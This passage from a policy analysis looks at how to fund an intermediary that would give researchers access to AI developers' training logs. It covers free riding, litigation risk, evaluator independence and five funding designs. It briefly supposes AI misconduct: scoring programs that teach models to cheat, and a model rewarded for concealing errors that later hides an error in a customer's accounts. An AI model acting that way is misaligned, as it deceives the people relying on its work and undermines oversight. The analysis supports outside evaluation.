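Skilled researchers are better informed than some audiences. They understand what a training log is, and they are scarce, so they could exert the kind of pressure that Grossman and Milgrom had in mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures on how often it worked.

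Events in autumn 2026 look a little like the predicted sequence. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI announced its own programme in November. But both companies were under heavy political pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and that alone could explain the timing. They also chose their own evaluators, which is a much weaker signal than opening the logs to anyone qualified.

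### Free riding

Published research helps developers that contributed nothing. If a study of one company's logs shows how a common type of scoring program teaches models to cheat, every competitor can fix its own scorer, but only the company that donated the logs risks embarrassment.

In the example, a developer that joins alone loses $6 million, so it has no reason to join. But if the research is also worth $4 million to each of its four competitors, they would gain $16 million in total, and the industry as a whole would be $10 million better off.

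If all five developers join and each set of logs produces equally useful research, every developer receives research worth $20 million instead of $4 million, for a net gain of $10 million. But a developer that left would still receive research worth $16 million from the other four and would pay nothing. It would be $6 million better off than if it stayed, so a voluntary agreement could fail even though every developer benefits from it.

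The usual remedy is to reserve some benefits for members. An intermediary could show findings to its donors six months before anyone else, but this would delay warnings to the public and might count as a reward under the DGA. A public list of participating developers would be safer and would cost almost nothing. A large customer or insurer could use it to decide which developers to buy from or insure.

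Developers also have some reason to care about one another's conduct because they share a reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and notes that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. If one company's failure leads to strict rules for all, each has an interest in how its rivals train their models. A developer might therefore fund research on other companies' logs before it agrees to donate its own.

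### Findings as evidence in court

A developer's lawyers would probably worry most about *F*, the loss from a damaging finding. Suppose researchers publish a paper in March reporting that a training run rewarded a model for concealing errors. In June the model conceals an error in a customer's accounts, and the customer sues. The customer's lawyers can cite the paper as evidence that the company knew about the fault and use it to identify which records to request.

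A developer that refused access would still face legal risk. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant records whether or not it has donated them, and raw logs would not normally be protected as communications with a lawyer. A plaintiff could also argue that a careful company would have found the fault itself. The intermediary mainly raises the chance that somebody notices the fault, and gives the company an earlier chance to fix it.

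In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, but it does not clearly bar the use of the study that prompted the repair.

Contracts can give a developer a little more protection from lawsuits. Johnson & Johnson's agreement with researchers forbids them to use the company's clinical trial data in litigation. An intermediary could adopt the same clause, but it could not stop someone who had not signed the agreement from reading the published paper and suing.

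A law could go further without hiding the facts. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, although the facts its investigators gather can still reach a court by other means. Legislators could treat an intermediary's published conclusions the same way. The developer would remain liable for harm, but plaintiffs would have to build their case from the underlying evidence.

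Brundage and colleagues call for targeted safe harbours, which are rules that protect people who do safety research or audits in good faith and follow established practices. They want these rules to leave no gap in liability. The rules would reassure researchers who fear that a developer might sue them, but would do less to reassure a developer that fears its customers.

### What developers already fund

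Developers have paid for outside safety research since at least 2023. That October, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, funded by the four companies and several philanthropists. In December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI systems, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. OpenAI has also offered researchers up to $1,000 each in credits for using its models. Neither the AI Safety Fund nor the OpenAI grant programme promised recipients access to training logs.

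The sums became much larger in 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, ten times the whole budget of the intermediary in the example. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that tests models and their safeguards and assesses whether the models are aligned.

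This is strong evidence that a leading developer can afford to fund an intermediary, but weaker evidence that it would choose to. The $1 billion is expected but not yet fully paid, and it supports an evaluator that Anthropic selected. The AI Safety Fund is closer to how an intermediary would be funded, because several companies paid into it, but it was about a hundredth of the size and did not put any company's confidential records at risk.

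Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company considered pooled or government funding better than paying its evaluator itself. Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Having said this publicly, Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse to pay into a well-designed pooled fund.

### Evaluators that refuse payment

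METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, which is their standard policy. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models. Refusing fees removes one reason to please a company, but the evaluator still needs the company's data and often its computers.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough even without fees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The objection about access is the stronger one, and no payment policy can resolve it. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful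 check, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how dangerous its models might be.

Accenture will accept payment, which creates the opposite difficulty. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture is probably large enough to meet the financial test. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even the full $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of that. The same sum would make almost any non-profit completely dependent on Anthropic. However, the Accenture unit that does the work might still care a great deal about keeping the contract.

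A payment policy for an intermediary should consider both whether a company pays and what share of the intermediary's budget it provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

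### Public statements in 2026

Leading developers have mostly supported outside review in their public statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the proposal, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the idea "excellent".

Amodei's September commitment came closer to offering access to training logs, because it would let evaluators assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators would have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But EconoTimes reported that when the programme began in October, Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. The two reports may both be right,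 since redactions can remove evidence without changing the conclusions.

The September announcement followed the resignation that week of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei may well have planned the commitment earlier, but a developer's willingness in such a week is weak evidence of what it will pay for when it is under less pressure.

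The main objections have come from outside the leading companies. Axios noted that critics feared regulatory capture, where large companies shape rules in their own favour, and that complex certification would be much harder for start-ups to afford. The Trump administration had publicly resisted a licensing agency for AI, although officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach would not work. An intermediary could address the concern about start-ups by basing fees on revenue and letting small developers join free.

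The leading companies mostly object to particular terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited evaluators in, but neither has offered to let an independent body decide which researchers may study its training logs, and nobody has yet agreed to pay for that part of the proposal.

### Five ways to fund an intermediary

| Design | Independence from developers | Durability | Why a developer would join | How it could leave |
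|---|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | Weak, because one company can end the budget | Lasts as long as the donor is interested | Quick to arrange, and the donor gets all the credit | By not renewing its grant |
| Pooled levy | Better, though all the members may dislike the same research | Moderate, since each departure raises the others' bills | Competitors pay too | By resigning, after any notice period |
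| Endowment paid in advance | Strong once the money has arrived | Very strong for the money, but not for the logs | A single payment while public attention is high | By withdrawing its logs, though not its money |
| Public co-funding | Fairly strong, but the body also depends on a government | Varies with elections and budgets | A smaller bill and more credible findings | By ending its own share |
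| Funding required by law | Strong if a public body sets and collects the fee | Lasts until legislators change the law | It has no choice | By leaving the market or lobbying for repeal |

*One donor* is the most likely way to start, because only one company has to agree. It suits a study of a single training run after an incident, with a fixed end date, but not a permanent archive, because the developer could threaten to cut funding whenever the intermediary approved a project the developer disliked.

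*A pooled levy* reduces free riding by making every member pay. The fee could depend on revenue or on the computing power used in training, so that no developer negotiates its own bill. The arrangement is fragile if membership is voluntary. If one of five equal contributors to a $20 million fund leaves, the others' fees rise from $4 million to $5 million each, and a second departure raises them to $6.7 million. Requiring departing members to pay for two more years would give the intermediary time to find other funding. A levy would also meet the 50% cap on industry funding suggested earlier only if other sources provided at least half the money.

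*An endowment* protects the intermediary best against a donor's change of mind. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, a permanent income of $20 million a year would require $500 million, or half of what Anthropic expects to spend with Accenture. Providing the same income for five years, and spending the whole fund in that time, would require about $89 million. A small project costing $2 million a year for three years would need a little over $5.5 million. The trustees should not invest the money in AI companies, because a finding that damaged those companies could reduce the intermediary's income.

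A developer that pays in advance can still withdraw permission to use its logs, because the DGA requires that withdrawing be easy. But if the payment is non-refundable, the intermediary can keep its staff and continue working on other companies' logs, so the developer has less to gain by leaving.

*Public co-funding* would become easier to justify under the Council's draft, which expressly supports it. The DGA does not forbid it now, so the change would mainly remove doubt. In the example, public money does little to persuade a developer, because the operating cost is not its main concern. The better reason for public funding is that researchers and the public would trust the findings more.

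*Funding required by law* would change the decision most. If a developer must pay the fee whether or not it donates logs, the fee is no longer a reason to stay out. American finance has precedents. Listed companies pay a fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, although those supervisors have legal powers that AI evaluators do not yet have.

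The law would have to treat money and data separately for the intermediary to remain a data altruism organisation. Legislators could require developers to pay without affecting its status, but data altruism has to be voluntary, so logs that developers were legally obliged to hand over would not qualify. Legislators might also want to discount the fee for developers that donated their logs, but a discount larger than the cost of preparing the logs would be a reward, which the definition of data altruism does not allow.
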